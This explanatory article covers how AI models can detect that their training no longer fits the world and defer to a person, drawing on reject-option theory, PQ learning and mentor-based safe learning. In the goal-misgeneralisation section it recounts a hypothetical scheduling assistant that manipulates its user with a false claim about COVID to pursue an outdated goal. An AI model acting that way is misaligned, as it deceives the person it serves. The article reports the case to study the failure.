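# Training AI models to ask for human input when their training is out of date

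## When a model's training no longer fits the world

An AI model learns from past data, but the world keeps changing after it is trained. Training it to ask for human input when its training is out of date means teaching it to notice when the conditions it learned under no longer hold, to pass the decision to a person in those cases, and otherwise to decide on its own. The subject draws on the statistical theory of classifiers that may decline to classify, which is more than fifty years old, and on recent research into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

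A language model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until it predicts text well. Further training on instructions and human preferences then shapes how it responds to users. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. A user can put new information into a conversation, and a developer can attach a search engine, but neither changes the weights. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why developers seldom update a released model in *LLMLagBench*, which presents a benchmark for dating the end of a model's training data. Retraining a large model is often impractical, and adding new data in increments can damage what the model already learned, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. So developers release a new model instead, and the old one stays in use.

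A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end, which developers usually state. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released on September 1, 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic promises there not to retire the model before September 2027, by which time its newest information will be at least fourteen months old. The same page lists a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a cutoff of February 2025. Anthropic calls this a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. The model's training data end later, in July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* Researchers therefore also measure an effective cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge ends in tests, which can differ from the stated date and vary by subject.

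A model's training cutoff applies only to its data. The training regime also includes the rewards and the conditions under which the model learned, and the model behaves as if all of these still hold. A model can therefore have current facts even when the rewards or conditions it was trained under are out of date.

### What changes when the world changes

Statisticians describe how inputs relate to answers with two probabilities. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that y is the right answer given x. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a bank might train a lending model on city applicants and then use it in the countryside, where incomes are different but the same finances still predict repayment. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, a new bankruptcy law might make some borrowers less likely to repay, even though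 their applications look the same as before.

A structural break is a lasting change in how some part of the world works, after which patterns learned earlier no longer hold. A temporary disruption, such as one bad month, does not count. One break can produce both kinds of shift. For example, a recession can change who applies for loans and who pays them back.

Covariate shift and concept shift cause errors in different ways. Training selects one of many possible functions that score well on the training data, and these functions can agree on all of that data but disagree on other inputs. Under covariate shift, the model receives inputs on which they disagree, which causes errors unless training happened to select the right function. Concept shift causes errors even in a model that learned the old relationship between inputs and outputs perfectly, because that relationship has changed.

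Whether a change counts as concept shift or as a shift in the inputs depends partly on what the input includes. If a legal limit changed last year, a question about it may have the same wording as before but a new correct answer, which is concept shift. If the prompt also includes today's date, the input is one that wasn't in the training data. The date doesn't supply the new limit, but it gives the model some reason to doubt the old one.

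### Three ways for training to go out of date

The easiest change to notice is an event after the training cutoff that the question itself gives a clue about. Pęzik and colleagues mention the question of who won the US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula on September 4, 2025. The date alone is enough to establish that a model whose data end in 2024 has no record of the match. The model can still name a winner, and with only two players it has an even chance of being right, so a correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. The clue can also be less obvious than a date. "On what date did George Foreman die?" presupposes that the boxer is dead. Foreman died on March 21, 2025, and a model with older data might well reply that he is alive.

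In a silent change, the same question acquires a different right answer. For example, someone might ask whether a factory worker's blood lead level calls for action. Nothing in the question points to a recent event, and a model trained on decades of documents can readily answer it. When Pęzik and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, they asked it indirectly whether levels of 15 micrograms per decilitre in manufacturing workers required intervention. The model answered from American standards with higher thresholds and gave no sign that its information might be old. According to a 2022 notice from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, those standards required general industry to remove a worker from lead exposure at 60 micrograms per decilitre and allowed the worker to return below 40.

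Europe had meanwhile cut its own limit on lead in workers' blood through *Directive (EU) 2024/869* (European Union, 2024), dated March 13, 2024. *Protection of workers* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the old limit as 70 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood (the same unit as micrograms per decilitre) and notes that the EU had not revised its lead limits in more than 40 years. A model trained on four decades of consistent documents has strong statistical grounds for confidence in the old limit. Meta gives December 2023 as Llama 3.1's training cutoff and released the model in July 2024, so it was already out of date on European lead limits at release.

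Pęzik and colleagues use this case to warn about outdated values, but they treat 15 as the European limit now in force, when it doesn't apply until January 1, 2029. Until then, the directive sets a binding limit of 30, with medical surveillance for any worker above 9. Member states had until April 9, 2026 to adopt these rules in national law. In Ireland the limit of 30 took effect the next day, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Limits down for on-the-job lead exposure* (2026). An Irish worker with a level of 40 was therefore within the limit at the start of that April and over it by the middle of the month. The same question about the limit has three different correct answers in under three years.

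The episode is weak evidence because it is a single exchange and the right answer depended on the country as well as the date. The American thresholds may have been correct for an American employer. Omitting the caveat was a mistake whichever country applied.

A model can also have its facts right and still fail because the goal it learned in training no longer matches what the user wants. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange the social life of a user named Alice, who liked to meet friends at restaurants. In that period, "book a restaurant" and "book whatever Alice prefers" led to the same reservations, so training could not distinguish the two goals. Once the pandemic begins, Alice asks for a video call, but the assistant persuades her to go out by claiming that vaccinated people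 can't catch COVID. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model's skills carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not, even though the feedback during training was correct throughout. In the dialogue the paper gives as the intended behaviour, the assistant asks Alice whether she would like to meet in person or online.

This is harder than the lead case because better information would not help. In the story, the assistant may already know full well that Alice prefers video calls. The scheduler is hypothetical, but Shah and colleagues observed the same pattern in real agents. One agent earned rewards in a simulated 3D world by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly.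 The agent observed these penalties, so its own inputs contained evidence of the change.

Another of their agents caused the change itself. It learned a game in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer of the apples that earned reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters and did not make this mistake. More varied training fixed the problem there because the researchers knew what to vary. Outside a game, too many conditions stay constant during training for anyone to list them all. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. They concede that they built many of their examples to display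 the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is.

### Answering, searching, stopping, asking

A model that encounters one of these changes can do several things besides acting as usual. It can hedge, which means answering but saying that it is unsure. It can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It can search for newer information. An agent, which is a model that takes actions such as sending messages or editing files, can stop before the next step. The model can also escalate, which means passing the decision to a person.

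Researchers draw these lines differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts hedging as partial abstention. In its scheme, a model abstains if any of three scores falls below a threshold: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the exchange fits human values. The third score covers refusals of dangerous requests. These have nothing to do with outdated training, so abstention rates that include them are of little use for measuring it.

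Unlike abstention, escalation also sends the decision to a person, who must spend time on it. A user who reads "I don't know" has no answer and may have nowhere to take the question.

Searching for a published fact, such as the tennis result or the lead limit, is usually cheaper and faster than asking a person. But a search helps only if the model runs it, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search tools may not recognise a question as time-sensitive if its wording doesn't show it, or may retrieve incomplete results. These failures do the most harm with silent changes.

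A model should ask a person when that person has the missing information or the authority to decide. Only Alice can say how she wants to meet this week, and only the employer can say which country the factory is in if the conversation hasn't mentioned it. The model also has good reason to ask before taking an action that nobody can undo, especially when published sources conflict. The person must be reachable before the decision is due and better placed than the model to answer. A safety officer who learned the limit of 70 twenty years ago and hasn't checked it since is no better placed than the model.

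Some proposals directly address the changed-aim case. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists building uncertainty about goals into a system as an experimental measure, so that the system gathers information or turns to human oversight when its instructions are ambiguous. Shah and colleagues suggest one way to do this, in which the system keeps many functions that fit the training data, instead of one, and defers to humans wherever the functions disagree. In the scheduler's case, "restaurants" and "whatever Alice prefers" would both fit the training data but recommend different bookings once the pandemic began. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a system that requires unanimity may defer far too often.

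### Four outcomes

Whether a model should have asked for help depends on what it would have done otherwise. The state of the world and the model's choice together give four possible outcomes.

| | The model acts | The model asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Training no longer applies** | Missed break | Justified request |
| **Training still applies and the model would be right** | Justified action | Needless escalation |

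Some real cases do not fit the grid. A model can make an ordinary error on a task that its training covers well, and asking for help with that task is not a waste. It can also be right by luck after its training has stopped fitting the world, as in the tennis match.

Asking for human input more often helps a model catch cases where its training no longer fits the world, but it also produces more needless escalations. A model that always asks saves nobody any work. A model can also keep asking when it no longer needs to. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown letters, which showed it asking the user for each value before computing the result. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

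When breaks are rare, needless requests are hard to avoid. Suppose breaks affect 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and a model asks for help on 90% of the affected tasks and 10% of the rest. Over 1,000 tasks, it makes 9 justified requests, misses one break, and makes 99 other requests, nearly all of them needless. The person answering gets 11 of these other requests for each justified one.

In selective prediction, a model answers only the inputs on which it is confident enough and abstains on the rest. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage. Lowering coverage reduces missed breaks only if the model is less confident on the tasks those breaks affect. This makes calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, important. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

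### The cost rule

How confident a model should be before it acts alone depends on the price of a question and the price of a mistake. Let c_l be the cost of asking, chiefly the labour of the person who answers, and c_w the cost of a wrong action. Let p be the probability that the model's own decision is right, and suppose for now that a right decision costs nothing and that the person always gets it right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Asking costs c_l whatever happens. Asking is cheaper when

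c_l < (1 − p) × c_w,

and rearranging gives the rule: ask when

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. The threshold is 0.50 if making an error is twice as bad as asking a question, and 0.98 if it is fifty times as bad. If they are equally bad, the threshold is zero and the model should never ask.

Chow derived this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. In the notation of *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the best classifier rejects whenever the probability of its top guess is at or below 1 − c. Dividing both costs in the earlier formula by c_w gives this version. The rejection cost can also vary from input to input, which suits cases where asking a person is more disruptive at three in the morning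 than at noon.

Chow's rule does not require precise confidence everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where the classifier should answer whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.80. Similarly, a model that has to detect a break does not need to work out how far its accuracy has fallen, as long as its confidence ends up on the correct side of the threshold.

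The same reasoning applies when the assumptions are relaxed, but the threshold changes. If the person is wrong with probability e, and their error also costs c_w, the model should ask when p < 1 − e − c_l/c_w. With c_l at $20 and c_w at $200, the threshold is 0.90 for a person who is never wrong and 0.85 for one who is wrong 5% of the time. The model can also search, though no search will find Alice's preferences for this week. If a search costs $1 and leads to the right answer 97% of the time, its expected cost is $1 plus 3% of $200, or $7, well below the cost of asking.

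Often nobody can put a number on the harm of a mistake or the burden of asking a question. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) analyses two formulations that don't require an explicit penalty for rejection, where the model declines to answer. A designer can fix an acceptable error rate and maximise coverage, the share of cases the model answers itself, or fix a minimum coverage and minimise errors. Either way, the designer is still implicitly judging how many mistakes a saved question is worth.

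DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, restate the rule for language-model agents that choose between carrying out a decision and handing it to a human. They prove that 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the model is perfectly calibrated. They then suppose that the model's confidence is off by a constant μ, so that it estimates a true probability p as p + μ. The model asks when p + μ is below the threshold, or equivalently when p is below the threshold minus μ. An overconfident model therefore behaves like a calibrated one with too low a threshold and acts when it should ask, while an underconfident model, for which μ is negative, asks when it should act. Expected cost rises with the size of the bias in both directions.

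Slight overconfidence adds little cost because acting just below the correct threshold costs only slightly more, on average, than asking. The difference grows as the model acts at lower probabilities of being right. Suppose again that asking costs $20, a wrong action costs $200, and the true probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A calibrated model then incurs an average cost of $19 per task. Overconfidence of 0.10 raises this only to $20, but overconfidence of 0.45 raises it to about $39. On a single task, an unnecessary request wastes at most $20, whereas a wrong action costs $180 more than asking would have.

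Chow assumed that the true probabilities are fully known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that this is rarely the case in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a 2000 study that used remote-sensing images, found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class.

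A structural break produces this kind of error. With asking still priced at $20 and a mistake at $200, the threshold for acting is 0.90. Before the break, the model's stated confidence is 0.95 and it is right 95% of the time. Acting has an expected cost of $10 and asking would cost $20, so the model correctly acts. Then the world changes and its accuracy on these tasks falls to 0.50. The inputs look no different, so its stated confidence stays at 0.95 and it acts again, even though acting now has an expected cost of $100 and asking would still cost $20. The cost rule is sound and the model applied it correctly, but the probability it used is no longer accurate.

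Routine checks may not reveal that a model's training no longer fits the world. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's proof concerns a bias that is the same on every task, but a change in the world can cause new errors on a few tasks and leave the rest unaffected. If accuracy falls from 95% to 50% on 10 tasks in 1,000, overall accuracy falls only to 94.55%. Anyone comparing that figure with the model's average confidence of 95% would conclude that the model is very well calibrated.

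At the same prices, a model that detects most breaks can still do worse than one that never asks, if it also asks too often on unaffected tasks. Suppose breaks affect 10 tasks in 1,000, and the model again asks on 90% of affected tasks and 10% of the rest. Its 9 justified requests save $80 each on average, or $720 in all. Each of its 99 other requests costs $20 and avoids an expected error cost of $10, for a net loss of $990. Overall, the model does $270 worse than one that never asks. If breaks affected 50 tasks in 1,000, it would do $2,650 better. How often a model should ask thus depends on how common breaks are, and its training data are a poor guide to that because they end before the next break.

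## What can be proved about asking for help under changed conditions

A model that asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold reacts to a change in the world only if the change lowers its confidence. Ordinary training does not ensure that it will. Researchers have proved guarantees for models that use other signals, such as how far a new input lies from familiar ones, or whether several models that fit the training data still agree. Each guarantee assumes that something stays the same, and that assumption determines which changes the guarantee covers.

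### Why confidence is a poor alarm

Lowering a selective predictor's confidence threshold makes it also answer inputs on which it is less confident, so its accuracy usually drops. The accuracy-coverage curve plots the accuracy of its answers against its coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare this curve with the best one that a model of the same overall accuracy could have. Suppose the model is right on a share a of all inputs. With a perfect ranking, every correct answer comes before every wrong one, so the accuracy at coverage c is

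1 when c ≤ a, and a/c when c > a.

A model that is right on 80% of inputs could avoid all errors by answering only those inputs. If it answered 90% of inputs, some answers would have to be wrong, and its accuracy on the inputs it answered could be at most 0.80/0.90, or about 89%.

Real models fall short of this ideal, and Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall into five parts. Some inputs do not determine the answer with certainty. The model may be too simple to learn the right rule, it may rank wrong answers above correct ones, and a finite test sample adds random error. The fifth part covers imperfect training and shift. Their shift experiments used synthetic data, CIFAR-10C (small photographs corrupted at graded levels of severity) and Camelyon17. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, adapted Camelyon17 to test whether a model trained to detect tumours in tissue slides from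 some hospitals can do so in slides from another. Rabanser and Papernot found that shift increased the shortfall beyond what the other sources of error caused. The analysis is also a chapter of Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025).

Some arithmetic shows how a silent change can do this. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It is 95% confident on 800 of them and right on 760, and it is 60% confident on the other 200 and right on 120. If it answers only the 800, its accuracy is 95%, against an ideal of 100%. Now suppose the right answers change for 100 of the confident questions, so that the model gets all 100 wrong. It is now right on 665 of the 800, or 83%. The ideal falls only to 98%, because the model would still be right on 785 of the full 1,000. The gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 15. A stricter confidence threshold does not help, because the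 affected questions are among those the model is most confident about.

Recalibration does not help much either. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual methods, which rescale confidence without changing the order of the inputs, rarely close the gap. In the example, recalibrating on new data would lower the model's confidence on all 800 questions from 95% to 83%. With an escalation threshold of 90%, the model would ask for help with all 800, although it would get 665 of them right. To do better, it needs a signal that separates the 100 affected questions from the other 700.

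One possible signal for when a model should ask for help is the distance between a new input and the training data. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) prove that a classifier's confidence in its top answer is the best possible signal if that confidence equals its true chance of being right. Modern networks often don't meet this condition, so Heng and Soh measure whether a new input is closer to training examples that the model classified correctly or to ones it got wrong. Abstention methods based on this idea outperformed existing ones in their tests on images and text under covariate shift, where a model might learn from photographs of cats and then have to recognise paintings of them. Distance is useful here because paintings look different from photographs, but many changes can't be detected from the input in this way.

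### The two-worlds argument

An employer could ask a model in March 2026, and again in May 2026, whether the Irish factory worker's blood lead level of 40 is within the legal limit. The right answer is yes in March and no in May, but the model would receive the same words both times and nothing else.

The model's behaviour can depend only on those words and perhaps on some random numbers, so it asks a person with the same probability, q, in both months. When it does not ask, it gives the answer it learned, which is yes. Asking is needless in March, so the rate of needless escalation is q. In May, the model misses the break whenever it does not ask, which happens with probability 1 − q. The two rates add up to 1, so a model that keeps needless escalations on such questions to 5% misses 95% of the breaks.

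The argument depends only on what the model receives, so a larger or better-calibrated model has the same limit. It applies to any concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) express the same limit as a quantity, λ, which is the lowest total of training error and later error that any single function available to the learner can achieve. Suppose the right answer has changed for inputs that make up 4% of cases both before and after the change. Any single function is then wrong about those inputs in one period or the other, so λ is at least 4%. A learner that has answers to the old questions but not to the new ones cannot calculate λ, because it depends on the new answers, so error bounds for learning under shift must include it as an unknown.

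A model can escape this argument only if it has an input that differs between the two worlds. The simplest is the date. Suppose legal limits of a certain kind each have a 4% chance of changing each year, and the model's training data are two years old. The chance that a given limit still stands is 0.96², or about 92%. If the model would be right 95% of the time under an unchanged limit, its chance of being right is now about 0.95 × 0.96², or 88%. If it is meant to ask for help whenever that chance is below 90%, it should ask. But it should then ask about every limit of this kind, even though about 92% of them have not changed.

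Fresh evidence is more specific. If the user supplies a notice of the new limit, or a search finds one, the May input differs from the March input in exactly the relevant respect. The model still has to give the notice more weight than decades of older documents.

Feedback on past decisions also distinguishes the two worlds. If a model is normally right 95% of the time, the probability of three errors in a row is 1 in 8,000. If a break has cut its accuracy to 50%, the probability is 1 in 8. Three consecutive errors are therefore strong evidence of a break, but the model has to make those errors to get the evidence. This may be acceptable when a mistake does little harm, but when one mistake can destroy a machine or kill a patient, the model has to ask before it has any feedback.

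### PQ learning

Covariate shift is easier to handle because the inputs themselves change. In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser introduced a way to learn under it called PQ learning. P is the distribution of training inputs, and Q is the distribution of inputs the model receives later. The learner gets examples from P with the correct answers and examples from Q without them. A hospital, for instance, might have old scans with diagnoses and new scans that no doctor has read yet.

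The learner must produce a classifier that can abstain and that meets two conditions, for some small number ε:

- On an input from Q, the probability that the classifier answers and is wrong is at most ε.
- On an input from P, the probability that it abstains is at most ε.

Both conditions are needed, because a classifier could satisfy the first alone by always abstaining and the second alone by always answering. They correspond closely to limiting missed breaks and needless escalations, except that the second covers only inputs like those in training, not every input the model would get right.

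The two conditions also limit how often the classifier abstains after the shift. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Abstaining is an event, so its probability under Q can exceed its probability under P by at most this distance. If the distance is 10% and ε is 1%, the classifier abstains on at most 11% of new inputs. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan note that no learner can guarantee accuracy under arbitrary shift unless it can abstain.

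Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, mention lung scans as a case where this matters. Many patients with COVID-19 have visible signs of it in their lungs, and no model trained on data from before 2019 could have learned from such scans. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

Kalai and Kanade warn that a learner may abstain on every new input, even when nothing has changed, if it keeps every function that fits the training data and abstains wherever any two of them disagree. For example, some of the candidate functions may match the true rule everywhere except at one input. If there is such a function for every input outside the training data, they all fit the training data, and the learner abstains on every new input.

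Kalai and Kanade avoid this by penalising abstention, as Chow did, and considering the new inputs as a batch. An error has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of α. Their learner first fits a classifier to the training data. It then chooses a probability of abstaining on each new input to minimise the average penalty in the worst case over every function that fits the training data. The learner abstains in a large unfamiliar region if one of these functions differs from the classifier across it, because that function could cause many errors. It has little reason to abstain when a function differs from the classifier at only one point, since this can cause only one error in the whole batch.

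They prove that the expected cost per input is at most

α × (distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where n is the number of training examples and also the number of new ones. The number d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of candidate functions is. It is the size of the largest group of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Suppose an abstention costs a tenth as much as an error, the distance is 10%, d is 10 and n is 100,000. The bound is then 0.010 + 0.004, or 1.4 errors' worth of cost per 100 inputs. Most of this is the price of abstaining in unfamiliar territory. The learner achieves it without knowing either distribution or where they differ.

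The penalty for abstaining affects the guarantee even when the inputs have not changed. In PQ learning, the classifier must rarely abstain on training-like inputs, whether or not any such inputs appear later. Kalai and Kanade report that Goldwasser and her co-authors proved this requirement causes an unavoidable loss of order √(d/n). With d at 10 and n at 100,000, √(d/n) is 1%, while d/n is 0.01%. Kalai and Kanade's bound shrinks at the faster rate, d/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, because they count only losses on the new inputs.

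Both approaches need unlabelled examples from the new conditions. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that these are necessary, so a model with only its original training data cannot have these guarantees. An operator would have to collect recent inputs and run the learner on them. Computation is another obstacle. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan report that earlier PQ algorithms were impractically slow even for linear separators, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. They gave much faster algorithms for these and some other simple classes, but only for well-behaved training distributions such as the Gaussian. Neither result applies directly to a language model.

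The most important assumption is that the same rule labels old and new inputs. A tumour must still count as a tumour at the new hospital, even if the slides look different. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover concept shift, and it provides no way to detect when the assumption fails. If employers ask the same questions about lead limits after the law changes as before, P and Q are identical and the distance between them is zero. A PQ learner would therefore abstain on at most a share ε of the questions, and its answers about the new limit would be wrong.

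### Abstaining with feedback after every case

PQ learning uses a batch of new inputs, whereas the learner in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) receives inputs one at a time and learns the right answer after each. Some inputs come from a fixed distribution. An adversary chooses the others and can insert as many as it likes, but cannot alter the right answers. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on inputs from the fixed distribution, but not for abstaining on the adversary's inputs.

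Earlier algorithms had to be given the distribution of ordinary inputs in advance, except for a few simple classes of functions. Yu and Blanchard removed this requirement for any class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its inputs beforehand. They also proved that a learner cannot make both wrong answers and needless abstentions arbitrarily rare. For any α between 0 and 1, there are problems with T inputs on which a learner must make, on average, at least T^α/32 wrong answers or at least T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions.

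With a million inputs and α at 0.5, the minimum is about 31 wrong answers or 500 needless abstentions. With α at 0.75, it is about 990 wrong answers or 16 needless abstentions, so a learner that keeps its needless abstentions below 16 on these problems must make nearly a thousand errors. These numbers are small next to a million, so a useful learner is still possible, but not one that almost never errs and almost never asks needlessly.

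Even with feedback, the guarantee does not cover concept shift, because it applies only when one fixed function labels every input. Yu and Blanchard analyse a version with incomplete feedback, in which the learner finds out the right answer only when it predicts rather than abstains. A model that asks a person for help often has the opposite problem, since the person supplies the answer when it asks, but the cases it handles alone may go unchecked.

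### Asking a mentor when mistakes are irreparable

Most learning algorithms try many actions and learn from the bad ones, which is unacceptable for a surgical robot. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can instead consult a mentor. At each step the agent observes an input and either acts on its own or asks what the mentor would do and does that. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

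The agent never observes these probabilities, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. Its goals are for its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps T grows, and for the share of steps on which it asks for help to fall towards zero.

Plaut and his co-authors first prove that no algorithm can achieve both goals in general. They place inputs on a line from 0 to 1 and divide the line into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks rarely enough, it never asks in most sections and has to guess in those.

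Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. In the construction, with its scale constant set to 1, a wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. After 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000. The mentor, who knows the safe action everywhere, is certain to survive. As the number of steps T grows, an agent whose share of questions falls to zero can face a version of this problem in which catastrophe is nearly certain.

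The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result assumes a limit on this complexity. The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must be simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are not catastrophic. One version of this condition is that the set has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in any one place.

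The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and his co-authors assume what they call local generalisation: if the mentor's action was right for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar one. Formally, for inputs x and x′,

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety, at x, of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where L is a constant. Without an assumption of this kind, they prove, the agent cannot avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's policy is simple.

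The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random on a small share of steps, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. A policy picked according to these weights then proposes an action. Before taking that action, the agent finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor recommended the same action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. With the right settings, the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps spent asking both approach zero as T grows.

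Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn rewards, in settings where one action can permanently change what is possible later. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help cannot tell which is which. They prove that, with a mentor and similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, and nobody resets it after a mistake.

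The share of steps on which the agent asks for help can fall extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on questions grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring the bound's other factors, which can also grow with n, a million steps allow about 32,000 questions when n is 1, about 534,000 when n is 10, and about 993,000 when n is 1,000. The bound grows this way because the agent has to cover the whole space of inputs with questions, and the number needed rises steeply with each dimension. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent a data set at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions. That setup is closer to the case of a model that has already been trained.

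Distance is also hard to measure well. The algorithm needs the exact distance between each new input and earlier ones, and Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped sharply at 3 millimetres, a useful measure would have to treat the two as far apart. Knowing where such jumps occur already requires a lot of knowledge about the world.

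For outdated training, the assumptions about the mentor matter most. The theorem assumes that the mentor answers every question before the agent must act and follows one fixed policy throughout. This policy need not be perfect, but the agent's performance is measured against it. A mentor who still applied the old lead limit would teach it to the agent, which could then satisfy the theorem while being wrong as often as the mentor. If the mentor learned of the new limit halfway through, the policy would no longer be fixed. A question the agent had already asked about would still be at distance zero from the earlier one, so the distance check would not prompt the agent to ask again.

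### Handing over when the environment behaves differently

A self-driving car trained on dry roads may have the right destination and still lose control on ice, because the car responds differently to the same controls. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies this kind of change, a shift in the dynamics of the environment, for agents that learn by imitating an expert.

The agent has recordings from the training environment that show each situation the expert faced and what the expert did. Its recordings from the new environment show only the situations, much as dashcam videos from another city show where good drivers went but not how they steered. The agent must stop only rarely in the training environment, and in the new one it must perform about as well as the expert until it stops.

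The algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with all the policies that match the expert's recorded actions. It picks one for the agent to follow and a few others as validators. The agent stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action from the policy it is following. All these policies agreed on the training data, so a disagreement indicates that the data don't determine what to do in the current situation.

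Consulting every matching policy would make the agent stop too often, the problem Shah and colleagues saw in requiring unanimity. Goel, Pei and Wang prove that a small group is enough. Suppose someone draws 19 validators at random and one more policy, the challenger, in the same way. By symmetry, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in use, so the challenger disagrees before all the validators at most 1 time in 20. A result from game theory extends this argument to give a way of choosing validators that works against every possible challenger, including the expert's own policy. The number of validators depends on the accepted rate of late stops, not on how long the task lasts or how many policies match the data.

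This construction applies to policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. With equal amounts of data from both environments, the bounds on the rate of stopping in training and on the loss before stopping in the new environment are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Four times as much data therefore roughly halves both bounds. For policies that choose partly at random, a single disagreement means little, so the agent adds up small differences over time and stops when the total passes a limit.

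Stopping is not always safe. If an agent stops driving halfway through a skid, someone else still has to bring the car under control. Goel, Pei and Wang therefore also analyse a handover, in which the expert takes control and finishes the task. They bound the cost of the whole journey, including the part after the handover, so an agent that meets the bound cannot routinely drive into situations that even the expert could not recover from.

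The researchers tested a simplified version in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The agent learned from 30 recorded landings without wind. It also received 30 unlabelled trajectories from a new environment, which had a wind blowing to the right and a stronger push at the start. Over 20 trials with three validators, the researchers varied how much disagreement the agent tolerated. As they raised this tolerance, handovers in the windless environment quickly fell to almost none, while handovers in the wind declined much more slowly. Over a range of settings, the agent therefore usually handed over in the wind and seldom did so without it. The test shows that the idea can work in one simple simulator, but the theorem's guarantee does not directly apply because the researchers used a practical shortcut to choose the validators.

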